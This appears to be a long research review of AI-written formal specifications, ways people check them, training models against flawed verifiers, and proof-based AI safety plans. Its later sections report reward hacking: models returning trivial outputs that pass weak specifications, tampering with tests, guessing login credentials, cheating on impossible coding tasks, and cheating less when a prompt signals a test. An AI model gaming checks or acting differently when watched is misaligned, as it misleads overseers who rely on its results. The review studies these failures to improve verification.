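In another, the program must choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a function to compare two rectangles by this ratio but never used it. Its specification accepted a 9-by-15 rectangle, whose ratio is about 17.1, although the sticks could also form a square, whose ratio is 16.

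### Twenty-six textbooks

The best-known attempt outside benchmarks is the library of translated textbooks that Meta released in May 2026. It began with one book. In March, *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reported that 30,000 AI agents had translated more than 500 pages of graduate-level combinatorics into Lean within a week, at an estimated cost no higher than the salaries of a team of experts.

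In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 26 open-access textbooks on subjects from topology to probability. The result, which they describe as a verified library, is called ATLAS. It has about 500,000 lines of Lean and 45,000 declarations, including definitions and intermediate lemmas. According to a Chinese-language summary of the paper (科研空间, 2026), the agents formalized 2,855 of the 4,007 statements they had to translate, or 71.3%. ATLAS therefore has about 16 declarations for every formalized statement that readers can look up in a book.

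Lean's kernel checked the proofs, but AI judges decided whether the statements were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote a reader who found no accurately formalized statements, but that reader had looked at only one book. Nobody has published an audit of a random sample from the whole library, so the share of statements that are accurately formalized is unknown.

Meta doesn't seem to have replied to that reader publicly, but its researchers concede part of the criticism in their talks. Meta lists the use of AI judges for faithfulness among the project's limitations, along with code below Mathlib's standard and the risk that different books define the same concept separately. In its slides, Meta (2026) lists work with Lean experts on faithfulness and "anti-cheating" as a next step.

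The wider dispute is about whether to do this kind of translation quickly. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) argues that automatic formalization now works at scale, so mathematicians should use it to build a library of all known mathematics. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five colleagues, all experienced Lean users, sympathize with the goal but are deeply concerned about the hurry. They think a badly made library would probably do lasting damage. They have good reason to worry, because a wrong definition affects every theorem that later users build on it.

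Newer projects make it easier to compare the translation with the original. In November, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a translation, about 16 million lines long, of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Permanent tags link each declaration to the passage it came from. The website of Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research papers, warns that people still need to verify that its statements are faithful. Mathematicians who formalize their own papers are in a better position to do this, because they know what they meant. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, therefore advise them to learn to read Lean even if an AI writes all of it.

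### When one misunderstanding passes every check

Suppose a model writes both a specification and a program on the mistaken assumption that two numbers share a factor only if both are even. The program pairs 3 with 6 as having no common factor, although both are divisible by 3. The proof still succeeds, and checking the program against the specification cannot reveal the mistake.

Wang and Sun (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, tested a system in which GPT-5.4 writes both a C program and its specification, and can revise either when verification fails. Of 435 problems, 298 ended with a program that passed verification. An AI-assisted check against the original problem descriptions then rejected 51 of the 298, about one in six, because the specification was too weak, contradicted the description or was unclear. An expert who labeled all 298 without seeing the results agreed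 with 290 of the check's decisions. The standard was lenient, since a specification could pass if it covered just one branch of the required behavior.

A model can write a faulty specification for a problem it understands. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification, and found that it could solve 153 of them in Python. It apparently understood most of these problems but failed to express them formally. Comparing its programs with its specifications would expose some of these mistakes, but would miss specifications that are too permissive, because a correct program satisfies those too.

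Separate prompts help little if the second includes the answer to the first. In AuxSpec, the same model wrote the natural and runnable versions of each postcondition in separate steps, but the prompt for the second version included the first. For nine of the 300 test problems, the specification was wrong even though a proof showed that the two versions agreed. A model from a different company had approved all nine of these specifications. The proofs still exposed two mistakes that the human reviewer had missed. In one, missing brackets made the postcondition reject every output, although it looked correct.

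Agarwal and colleagues also had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, and it approved 49 of 191 faulty ones. They didn't give the same specifications to another model, so the result doesn't show whether a different judge would have caught more.

Their other data allow a rough test of whether different models fail independently. Gemini failed on 22.2% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 42.2%, and Claude on 48.9%. If these failures were independent, all three models would fail on 0.222 · 0.422 · 0.489 ≈ 4.6% of the problems, or about 27. The same calculation works for three separate attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex.

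| Who tried each problem | Expected to defeat all three if failures were independent | Actually defeated all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, three times | 47 | 142 |
| Gemini, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude, once each | 27 | 95 |

In both cases, joint failures were at least three times as common as they would be if failures were independent. By this crude measure, failures were no more independent across three companies' models than across three attempts by one model. Part of the overlap arises because some problems are harder than others. Two models can fail on the same problem for different reasons, but sometimes they make the same mistake. In a problem about rectangles, both GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini left out the guarantee that all but at most one of the rectangles share a point.

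Researchers could count these failures because people already knew what the specifications should require. LeetCode's problems have reference solutions, Codeforces has years of judged programs and hacks, and a textbook contains the statements that its formal translations should match. High scores on such problems are good evidence that an AI can formalize requirements people have already settled, but much weaker evidence that it can decide what a new task should require.

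## How can people check a specification they did not write?

A user's request for a program that removes duplicates from a list has two reasonable readings. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every repeated number and return 1, 3, 4. An AI can write a precise specification for either reading and prove that a program meets it. Lahiri (2026) uses this example in *Intent Formalization* to argue that only the user can say which specification is correct.

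Lahiri, who works at Microsoft, uses the term *intent formalization* for translating what people want into specifications that a computer can check. The easiest kind to write is a test, which might require a program to turn 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 3, 4. A *contract* is a more general condition that the computer checks whenever the program runs. It might require every number in the result to appear exactly once in the input. People can also state conditions in a logical language, and a verifier can prove before the program runs that they hold for all possible inputs. The most complete specifications contain enough detail for software to generate the program from them. Lahiri's group has done this for programs that read 20 standard network formats.

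A user can judge a single test at a glance, but the specifications that give stronger guarantees are harder to judge by reading. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in the specification language rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions, but that doesn't show they would have noticed a fault. In the tax-law study, most of the students who felt able to certify the code had missed its mistake. Simpler notation helps somewhat. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar where one speaker described an experiment in which 181 participants understood logical formulas better when the formulas had fewer negations and operators.

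### Accepting and rejecting examples

People often find an example easier to judge than a formula. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) gives the example of a university's rule that only students can be enrolled in courses. A specification of this rule is too strict if it rejects an enrolled student, and too loose if it accepts an enrolled professor who isn't a student.

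Good examples have to be varied. One wrong attempt at this rule states that every student is enrolled in some course. It doesn't stop anyone else from enrolling, so the example of the enrolled professor reveals the mistake. Another attempt forbids professors to enroll. It classifies both examples correctly, but it wrongly rejects an enrolled person who is both a professor and a student, and wrongly accepts one who is neither.

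Cunha and Macedo had GPT-5 write examples for 43 such rules and ran them against thousands of wrong specifications that students had submitted. An average of 38% of the wrong specifications went unnoticed with one valid and one invalid example per rule, and 6.4% with five of each.

These averages leave out the rules for which GPT-5 got an example wrong. Several of its errors concerned the rule that a professor cannot teach colleagues. Like many students, GPT-5 assumed that "colleagues" meant all other professors, but the intended meaning was professors who teach a course together. A person therefore has to confirm the examples too, which takes much less time than writing them but works only if the person notices the misreading.

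Even a good counterexample may not help people repair a specification. Cunha told the seminar about a large study in which students saw different kinds of hints about their mistakes. Only hints that gave the exact location of the error improved their immediate performance.

A single example can make up for a missing condition if the programmer is cooperative. Marron (2026), in *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling*, takes the sorting specification that doesn't require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, and adds the example that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. Any cooperative AI will infer the missing condition from this example. But an untrusted prover could return 1, 2, 3 for that input and an empty list for every other, and still satisfy the specification.

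### Questions that separate rival readings

People have time to check only a few examples, so it helps to choose them well. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system that has an AI write several candidate programs and asks the user about inputs for which the programs give different outputs. If the user wants the elements that two lists share, the system might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who says no has specified that the result shouldn't contain repeats.

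In a later version, the system scores each question by dividing the number of candidates in the smaller group by the number in the larger. If eight candidates split four and four, the score is 1, and either answer eliminates half of them. A split of seven and one scores 1/7. With even splits, three questions reduce eight candidates to one.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this version on 15 people, nine of them from academia. Each participant did three short Python tasks, each with a different assistant, and in each task had to find the correct program among five. With two of the assistants, participants first answered questions about two tests, and the assistant removed the programs that contradicted their answers.

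| What participants did before choosing | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Approved or rejected two tests | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Supplied the right output for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, not the differences in time. The researchers also picked tests that would eliminate at least one faulty program, so the study shows that people make good use of helpful questions, but not how often an AI will find them.

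One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Every participant who was shown this answer approved it, but half of those who had to work out the answer themselves wrote 3, which eliminated the only correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved 3 if the AI had suggested it. Some questions are also too hard for most users, such as what a program should return when asked for the 100th prime number.

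The method's main weakness is that a question scores zero when all the candidates agree on it, so if they all share a misunderstanding, the user never learns of it. Models from different companies often fail on the same problems, so using several of them gives only limited protection.

### Broken outputs and expected consequences

People can also check whether a specification rejects clearly wrong outputs. Lahiri describes automating this by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification still accepts them. In one case, GPT-4 had written a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required that everything in the result appear in both lists, and that nothing appear twice. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", yet it accepts an empty result for any two lists. The fix is to require that the result contain an element *exactly when*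 both lists do. The automatic check also found two other specifications that the reviewers had mislabeled, and two with copying errors that the reviewers had missed.

The check takes almost no human time once people have confirmed a few correct outputs. But it finds only the kinds of mistake that the alterations imitate, and some altered outputs are also correct. For example, if the order of the result doesn't matter, 3, 2 is as correct as 2, 3.

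People can also list facts that ought to follow from a specification and have an AI try to prove them. For the divisor program, an attempt to prove that the answer is never negative would fail, exposing the missing sign check. Cunha and Macedo recommend this even for consequences that look trivial.

This can take a lot of work for a large specification. Pamela Zave, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the seminar that 62% of the code in her formal model of computer networks exists only to validate it. The method also misses any property that nobody thinks to expect. For example, before the KRACK attack, few people would have listed "a device installs each key only once".

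### Two formal versions of the same idea

If two people or AI systems formalize a requirement separately, a proof assistant can compare the two versions. A proof that they are equivalent is some evidence that both are correct. If they differ, a case where they give different answers is a good one to ask the user about.

However, a proof of equivalence can be hard to find. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) used software to try to prove the equivalence of 183 pairs of AI translations of university-level theorems. Two AI judges had accepted both translations in each pair, and an expert had confirmed one of the two. The software proved 113 pairs equivalent, but only 67 of the 137 pairs written in noticeably different ways. The remaining pairs may also be equivalent, so a person would have to check them or leave them unresolved.

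The two versions may also share a misunderstanding. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues don't treat agreement between their AI judges as independent confirmation.

A human-written specification may be a better check on an AI-written one. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), 59 AI-written and 50 human-written specifications passed validation on the same benchmark, each group covering about a third of the problems. The two groups had limited overlap, which suggests that people and AI fail on different problems. But if a person has to write a second specification, the AI's version no longer saves them much work.

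### Translating the specification back into English

Someone who can't read Lean can ask a second AI to translate a formal statement back into English. The second AI must not see the original English, or it may repeat what the statement was supposed to mean.

Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, tested this on three libraries of AI-written Lean, comparing it with an AI judge that read the Lean code directly. In their own library, which covered a textbook on differential equations, the direct judge found a definition that covered only one of three quantities, theorems with added assumptions, and a result about matrices of any size n that the Lean version proved only for n = 1 to 7. Two experts checked 20 of its verdicts and agreed with 18. In the other two, the judge had flagged a faithful statement.

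The two methods often disagreed, giving the same verdict on 73% to 78% of statements, depending on the library. Agreement was highest for the combinatorics textbook that Meta's agents had translated, but each method approved slightly more than 80% of that book's statements, so they would have agreed on about 70% even if their verdicts had been unrelated. The direct judge classified 253 of the book's 1,438 statements (18%) as different from the original, which is a rough first estimate of how common the problem is that readers of Meta's library had complained about.

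A fluent translation can also hide a fault. In English, the false Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem begins "for all natural numbers a, b and c", which sounds right to readers who take the natural numbers to start at 1. The translator has to mention that Lean's natural numbers include 0.

Human readers don't always agree either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three reviewers independently judged the same translations, and each pair agreed on 76% to 91% of them. As AI translators improve, reviewers may also spend more of their time on false alarms. The older AI judges rejected 54 translations from two recent models, but a closer review, also by AI, found real errors in only four.

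*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) uses back-translation to help students. A student writes a proof in ordinary language, the system translates it into Lean, and the student can click on each step to read the Lean translated back into ordinary language. The system was studied with 23 participants. Because language models translate in both directions, an error in the back-translation could hide an error in the translation into Lean.

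*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that mostly avoids this problem. The system uses fixed rules to turn most of a program into structured English. An AI then compares the English with the user's request and asks the user about lines that don't seem to match. After the user answers, other software checks the program against the conditions the user confirmed. Yuan and colleagues had earlier examined about 400 bugs in AI-written code and found that more than four in five were recognizable from such a description.

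In most of their experiments, a language model that could see the correct solution stood in for the user. The share of programs that passed every test rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and benchmark. They also ran a study with eight people, half of whom had little programming experience. The success rate was within the range of the simulations, but participants divided their time among four methods, so only 16 attempts used this one.

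People have to answer a lot of questions, though. With GPT-5.4, the system asked about nine questions per general programming task and 86 per finance task. More than half of the questions led to a change in the code, but they noticeably slowed people down on short tasks. On longer tasks, no other method tested matched the system's accuracy in as little time. The system still missed requirements that the request never mentioned and mistakes that depended on financial knowledge the model lacked.

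### When a proof is evidence for its statement

All these methods examine the statement itself, but a proof of the statement can also be evidence that it was written correctly. Buzzard's best evidence for Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups was that Axiom's agents had proved it. A false statement has no proof, so the proof rules out every mistake that would have made the statement false.

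The classification theorem says that every finite simple group is on a specific list. Most mistakes in the definitions of the sporadic groups on that list would have made the theorem false. If an error replaced one sporadic group with some other group, the real one would be missing from the list and would be a counterexample.

Bayes' theorem shows how much this evidence is worth. Let p be the probability, before the proof, that a statement is faithful. Let a be the chance that the prover succeeds if the statement is faithful, and b the chance that it succeeds if the statement isn't. Then

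Pr[faithful, given a proof] = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

For a theorem like the classification, the chance a that a faithful statement gets proved is high, because mathematicians already believed the theorem and had a proof to follow. The chance b that an unfaithful statement gets proved is low, because most mistakes make the statement false. If the probability p that the statement is faithful is only 50% before the proof, a is 90% and b is 5%, the proof raises that probability to about 95%.

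With open problems, a proof can instead make it less likely that the statement is faithful. In the earlier example of 100 open problems, the prover solved three that were trivially misstated and only two others, so a proof lowers the chance that a statement is faithful from 97% to 40%.

Even in the classification, some mistakes would make the theorem easier to prove. A family defined too loosely would add groups that don't belong on the list, and the theorem would still hold. A separate proof that every group on the list is finite and simple would expose such additions. The definition of "simple" might also cover too few groups. If it allowed only commutative groups, the sporadic groups would drop out of the theorem, and almost nothing would be left to prove. That mistake is unlikely because Mathlib already defines simple groups and many people have used the definition. Readers with limited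 time should start with the definitions where a mistake would make the theorem easier to prove.

When an AI proves its own plan safe, the situation is closer to solving an open problem. Nobody believed beforehand that the plan was safe, and any gap in the definition of "safe" makes a proof easier to find. A successful proof is therefore little evidence that the definition is right.

### When nobody knows the right answers

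Researchers could measure how well these methods work because they had correct answers to compare with. Cunha and Macedo had a correct version of every rule, and Yuan and colleagues' simulated users could see the solution. For work beyond human ability, people may not know the right answer to any hard example, a problem that affects some methods more than others.

| Method | What remains without answers to hard examples |
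|---|---|
| Accepting and rejecting examples | Only cases simple or extreme enough for people to judge |
| Questions that separate rival readings | Useful if the readings also differ on a simple case |
| Broken outputs | Useful where people can recognize a failure without knowing the best answer |
| Expected consequences | Mostly intact, since people can state general principles |
| Two formal versions | Intact, but people may be unable to settle a disagreement |
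| Translation back into English | Intact if readers understand the concepts |
| Success in proving the statement | Weak, because nobody had reason to believe it beforehand |

Engineers may be unable to say which of two national power grid plans is better, but they can tell that a plan that leaves a hospital without electricity is unacceptable. They can also list general principles, although these may be wrong. For example, an extra power line can make a grid less safe by redirecting current and overloading other lines, though someone might expect that it never would. If an expected consequence of the specification turns out to be false, people have to work out whether to change the specification or the expectation.

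The table also assumes an expert reader. A working group at the seminar that included Zave and Cunha called it a bad idea to encourage non-experts to use AI to build formal models of a field, because they can't properly evaluate what the AI writes. On tasks where AI surpasses every expert, the experts may have the same problem.

The most hopeful evidence is that small examples can expose wrong specifications. Cunha and Macedo found by exhaustive search that, for most of their rules, two valid and two invalid examples could expose every wrong specification in their collection. Each example had at most three people, three courses and so on, which is small enough for people to judge. Choosing the right examples is hard without knowing the mistakes in advance, but an AI can generate many and ask people to judge the ones that rival specifications classify differently.

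Some faults appear only at larger sizes, though. The Lean version of the matrix theorem matched the textbook for every size up to 7, so no example in that range would have revealed the gap. The AI judge found it by comparing the Lean code with the textbook, which states the theorem for every n.

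## What happens when a model is trained against a flawed verifier?

None of these methods catches every fault, so developers will sometimes train models against specifications that accept wrong answers. They now do much of this training through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program scores each of the model's answers, for instance by running tests or checking a proof. RLVR works like the reinforcement learning used for self-proving models.

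Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of what happens when that program makes mistakes. In the usual form of RLVR, the model answers the same question several times. An accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. Each answer then gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a question. If the verifier accepts four, each accepted answer has an advantage of 1. If it accepts only one, that answer has an advantage of about 2.6. If it accepts none, the model learns nothing from the question. On hard questions, the model therefore learns from rare acceptances, each with a large effect. When a gap in the specification causes one of these acceptances, the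 model learns to use the gap.

### Why hard tasks suffer most

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's attempts is a wrong answer that a faulty specification accepts. On a hard task, only 1 in 10,000 is correct. In a million attempts, the verifier accepts 1,000 wrong answers and 100 correct ones, so about 91% of the accepted answers are wrong. On an easy task that the model solves half the time, the verifier still accepts 1,000 wrong answers but also accepts 500,000 correct ones, so only about 0.2% of the accepted answers are wrong.

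The same flaw therefore does the most harm on the hardest tasks, which people are often least able to judge for themselves.

If a developer samples answers to the hard task until the verifier accepts one, the accepted answer has a 91% chance of being wrong, no matter how many attempts the developer allows. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that resampling can raise accuracy only up to a limit if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. On two coding benchmarks, they found that the best number of attempts was often below 10, because with more attempts the harm from wrong programs outweighed the benefit of finding more correct ones.

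Training also makes the model use the gap more often. For simplicity, we can assume that it raises the probability of every accepted kind of answer by the same factor. Wrong answers that pass still outnumber correct ones by ten to one, but both gradually replace the answers that fail. By the time nearly all of the model's answers pass, it uses the gap on about 91% of its attempts, up from 0.1% at the start.

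Something similar happened in *Countdown-Code* (2026), an experiment in which models could earn the reward by tampering with the test program. Gupta and Joshi report that six models first learned from worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and at the peak they cheated on 80% to 90% of attempts. The other four cheated little or not at all, so training against a flawed verifier doesn't always teach a model to exploit it.

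### Sound for what people wrote

A model can almost never trick a proof checker's kernel, but it can exploit a weak specification without doing so. An earlier survey, cited by Gupta and Joshi, nonetheless presents RLVR as practically free of such gaming because a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

Without its sum check, for example, the divisor verifier is still perfectly sound for finding *some* common divisor. But if people wanted the greatest common divisor, its soundness error on the input 36 and 84 is 100%, because a prover that answers 6 will succeed every time. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only how often an untrained model gives such an answer, and training searches for provers that give it more often.

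The problem is worse when the model also writes the specification, because a proof then certifies whatever the model chose to state, as *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model earned rewards for specifications that compiled and that a given program satisfied. It learned to write weak ones that were trivial to verify, and the researchers had to add a reward for stronger specifications. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that a specification with no real requirements earns more than a serious attempt, because it passes verification and the serious attempt often fails. Its training procedure therefore gives no reward for conditions that are always true. This stops the emptiest specifications, but one that lacks a single important condition would still pass.

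### A model that learned to use weak specifications

The clearest experiment with a formal verifier is in Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Tan trained a model with about 7 billion parameters to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each of the 618 training tasks gave the model an English description and a formal specification of the program. The model earned full reward if Dafny verified its program, and a tenth of that if the program compiled but failed verification. A separate check gave zero reward to any answer that changed the specification or switched off verification.

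On 265 tasks kept out of training, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan looked at the answers to five of these tasks and found that the model had come to rely on short, repetitive programs. One task's specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. Another specification contained a function that computed the area of a farm, and the model's program just called that function.

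The first case matters more for oversight because the program is wrong, and anyone who relied on its proof would be misled. The second program defeats the purpose of a training exercise because it taught the model nothing about writing programs, but it still gives the right area to a user who wants it.

To get better specifications, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for faithfulness, difficulty and how much of the solution they revealed. Tan kept the 1,149 that passed. In a new training run on these tasks, the reward on unseen tasks peaked at 24.7% and then fell to 9.7%. Later, when the model could make up to four attempts at a task and read the verifier's error messages, training raised the share of verified programs to 31.1%.

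The second set of tasks was harder, came from more sources and used a different answer format, so the drop from 58.1% to 24.7% doesn't measure how much of the first score came from gaming. Tan also inspected too few answers to estimate an overall rate of gaming. The thesis does show that a score can rise steeply for reasons that have little to do with the skill developers want.

### Rates in leading models

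Larger models do this too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that some computer-use training environments had accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials, and that the behavior spread to environments kept out of training. Anthropic audited every environment of this kind and removed the faulty ones from later training runs. It also found that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any of its recent models.

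Researchers can measure the tendency by giving models tasks with no honest solution, so that any pass must come from exploiting the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) did this for coding and found that leading models cheated frequently, and that stronger models generally cheated more. Newer Anthropic models have improved on similar tests. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When instructed not to cheat, Mythos Preview cheated on 20.0% and Opus 4.6 on 37.5%.

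The newest figures are tentative. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested models on an unfinished benchmark of tempting shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcuts about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But in one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when a line in the prompt said that the benchmark measured behavior. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Low rates on such tests may understate how often newer models take shortcuts when nothing suggests a test.

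Clearer tasks and stricter checkers seem to help. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three commercial coding agents gamed ambiguous problems far more often than unambiguous ones, although only 9 of the 154 problems were ambiguous. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of 13 leading models in which hardening the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the real success rate. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding model by testing its programs in a separate environment, removing traces of the reference solution, and having an AI judge look for gaming among the answers that passed.

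The selection effect also occurs in practice. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that, on hard problems, leading coding models tend to get the answer from another source instead of working it out.

### Errors that training can tolerate

Many verifiers make mistakes, yet training against them has produced much better models. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. The model's score on a set of math problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards.

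Random errors are tolerable because no kind of wrong answer benefits from them consistently. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a correct one. Correct answers then pass more often than wrong ones by

(1 − ρ⁻) − ρ⁺ = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If a verifier accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 40% of correct ones, correct answers still pass more often, at 60%. Training therefore still favors correct answers, though the model learns more slowly. If both error rates are 50%, correct and wrong answers pass equally often, so the rewards contain no information about correctness.

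*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compares random verifier errors with errors a model can learn to trigger. The researchers trained models to add decimal numbers, using a perfect verifier to which they had added flaws. Random errors mostly just delayed learning. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and stopped improving at 64.3% correct, compared with 85.6% under the perfect verifier. When the trigger word was "python", the model began writing code and making up the code's output, and its accuracy collapsed to 0.6%. Collapse could happen even when the verifier's initial error rate was very low, so that rate didn't predict it.

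A third flaw was accepting answers that were only close to correct. Within about 50 steps, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. More exact answers then earned little extra reward, and the model's accuracy leveled off. Developers who accept approximate answers should expect a model's answers to be as imprecise as the verifier allows.

The tolerance for random errors also has limits. Another model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Researchers disagree about how harmful it is when answer keys contain the model's own typical mistakes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found results close to normal in most settings with up to 30% of the answers wrong, but *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level. The dispute is partly about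 what counts as a serious loss. By Gupta and Joshi's account, the second paper measured an average drop of 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers and 9.8 points when all of them were wrong.

### Which gaps a model can learn

A formal specification that accepts a wrong answer once will accept it every time, because its errors are not random. Whether training makes the problem worse depends on whether the model produces such answers often enough, and whether exploiting the flaw on one task helps on others.

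*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with real flaws instead of planted ones. Two copies of a small coding model trained on the same 250 tasks. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a stricter set of about 105 per task. The original tests accepted many programs that the stricter ones rejected, and an audit found that about half of these programs were wrong. Yet after 400 steps, the two copies differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new tasks, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs hadn't grown.

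The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and the model had been writing similar ones before training. They also had little in common, so the model had no general trick to learn. This is the best evidence that a verifier that accepts some wrong programs can be harmless, but it comes from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. A stronger model might learn to look for gaps in general, just as Anthropic's models went on to guess credentials in new environments.

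Zhang's result also suggests that a mistake in a shared definition is more dangerous than one in a single task's statement. Reusing definitions makes specifications easier to write, but if thousands of tasks use the same faulty definition of "safe", a model may earn rewards on all of them with one trick.

### Finding accepted errors

Developers can look for gaps in a verifier before training a model against it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes feeding the verifier many altered answers to see which wrong ones it accepts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong code. That prediction relied on the stricter tests, which developers won't have for a new kind of task.

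*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that what developers normally observe during RLVR, including the rewards, is not enough in general to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Developers also need separate judgments of whether some of the accepted answers are correct. With enough of these judgments, a correction can make accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely.

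The audits may have to be frequent. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this every tenth step was enough to delay improvement that would otherwise have plateaued, but preventing a collapse required doing it every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the words that triggered the flaw.

In the earlier example, an auditor who checked two accepted answers to the hard task would have a 99% chance of finding a wrong one. For the easy task, the auditor would need about 1,500 checks for a 95% chance. Audits therefore need fewer checks on hard tasks, but only if the auditor can recognize wrong answers to them.

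## What must people specify in oversight plans built on proofs?

Some researchers want proofs about an AI system's effects on the world as well as about its answers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, describes a family of plans that each have three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that the AI will certainly or very probably meet the specification if the world model is right.

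The divisor verifier needed no world model, because 12 divides 36 whatever happens in the world. But the safety of a power-grid plan depends on when cables overheat, how much electricity people use on a cold evening and what operators do in an emergency. The world model must include all of this before anyone can prove the plan safe. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help build such models and human experts to audit them. Dalrymple also designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme along these lines, for the British research agency ARIA. Its goal is to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI systems.

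Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also contributed to the 2024 paper, had made a related proposal a year earlier in *Provably Safe Systems*. Their plan starts with hardware that runs a program only if the program comes with a proof that it meets certain requirements. People would still write the requirements, but AI would write the proofs. AI would also extract readable programs from neural networks, because it is very hard to prove anything about the networks directly.

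### When the world model is wrong

Suppose a verifier accepts a proof that, according to the world model, an AI violates its specification with probability at most ε. Let m be the probability that the model gets something important wrong, and f the probability that the specification permits something harmful. If the model is right and the specification permits nothing harmful, then harm can only come from a violation, so

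Pr[harm] ≤ ε + m + f.

If ε is one in a million, m is 2% and f is 1%, the bound is about 3%. A better prover can reduce ε, but not m or f.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues, in effect, that m will stay large for the threats people fear most. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the model does. Engineers can model a bridge well, but nobody can predict in detail how a new virus will behave in the body or how a society will react to propaganda. People also can't measure the starting conditions precisely enough to make such predictions. Even when people can model a machine, someone has to inspect it to confirm that it matches the proof's description. Dickson doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time to help.

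Defenders of the approach, including Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, reply that a model doesn't have to be perfect if it is conservative, meaning that it allows for everything engineers can't rule out. If they know only that a cable can carry between 90 and 110 megawatts, they can require a proof that works for every value in that range. This lowers m, but it also makes proofs harder to find, and a prover may fail to show that any useful plan is safe. It also doesn't help with dangers that nobody thought to include. Dickson's objection therefore remains strong for biology and politics, but it is much weaker for computers, because engineers build processors to follow written rules.

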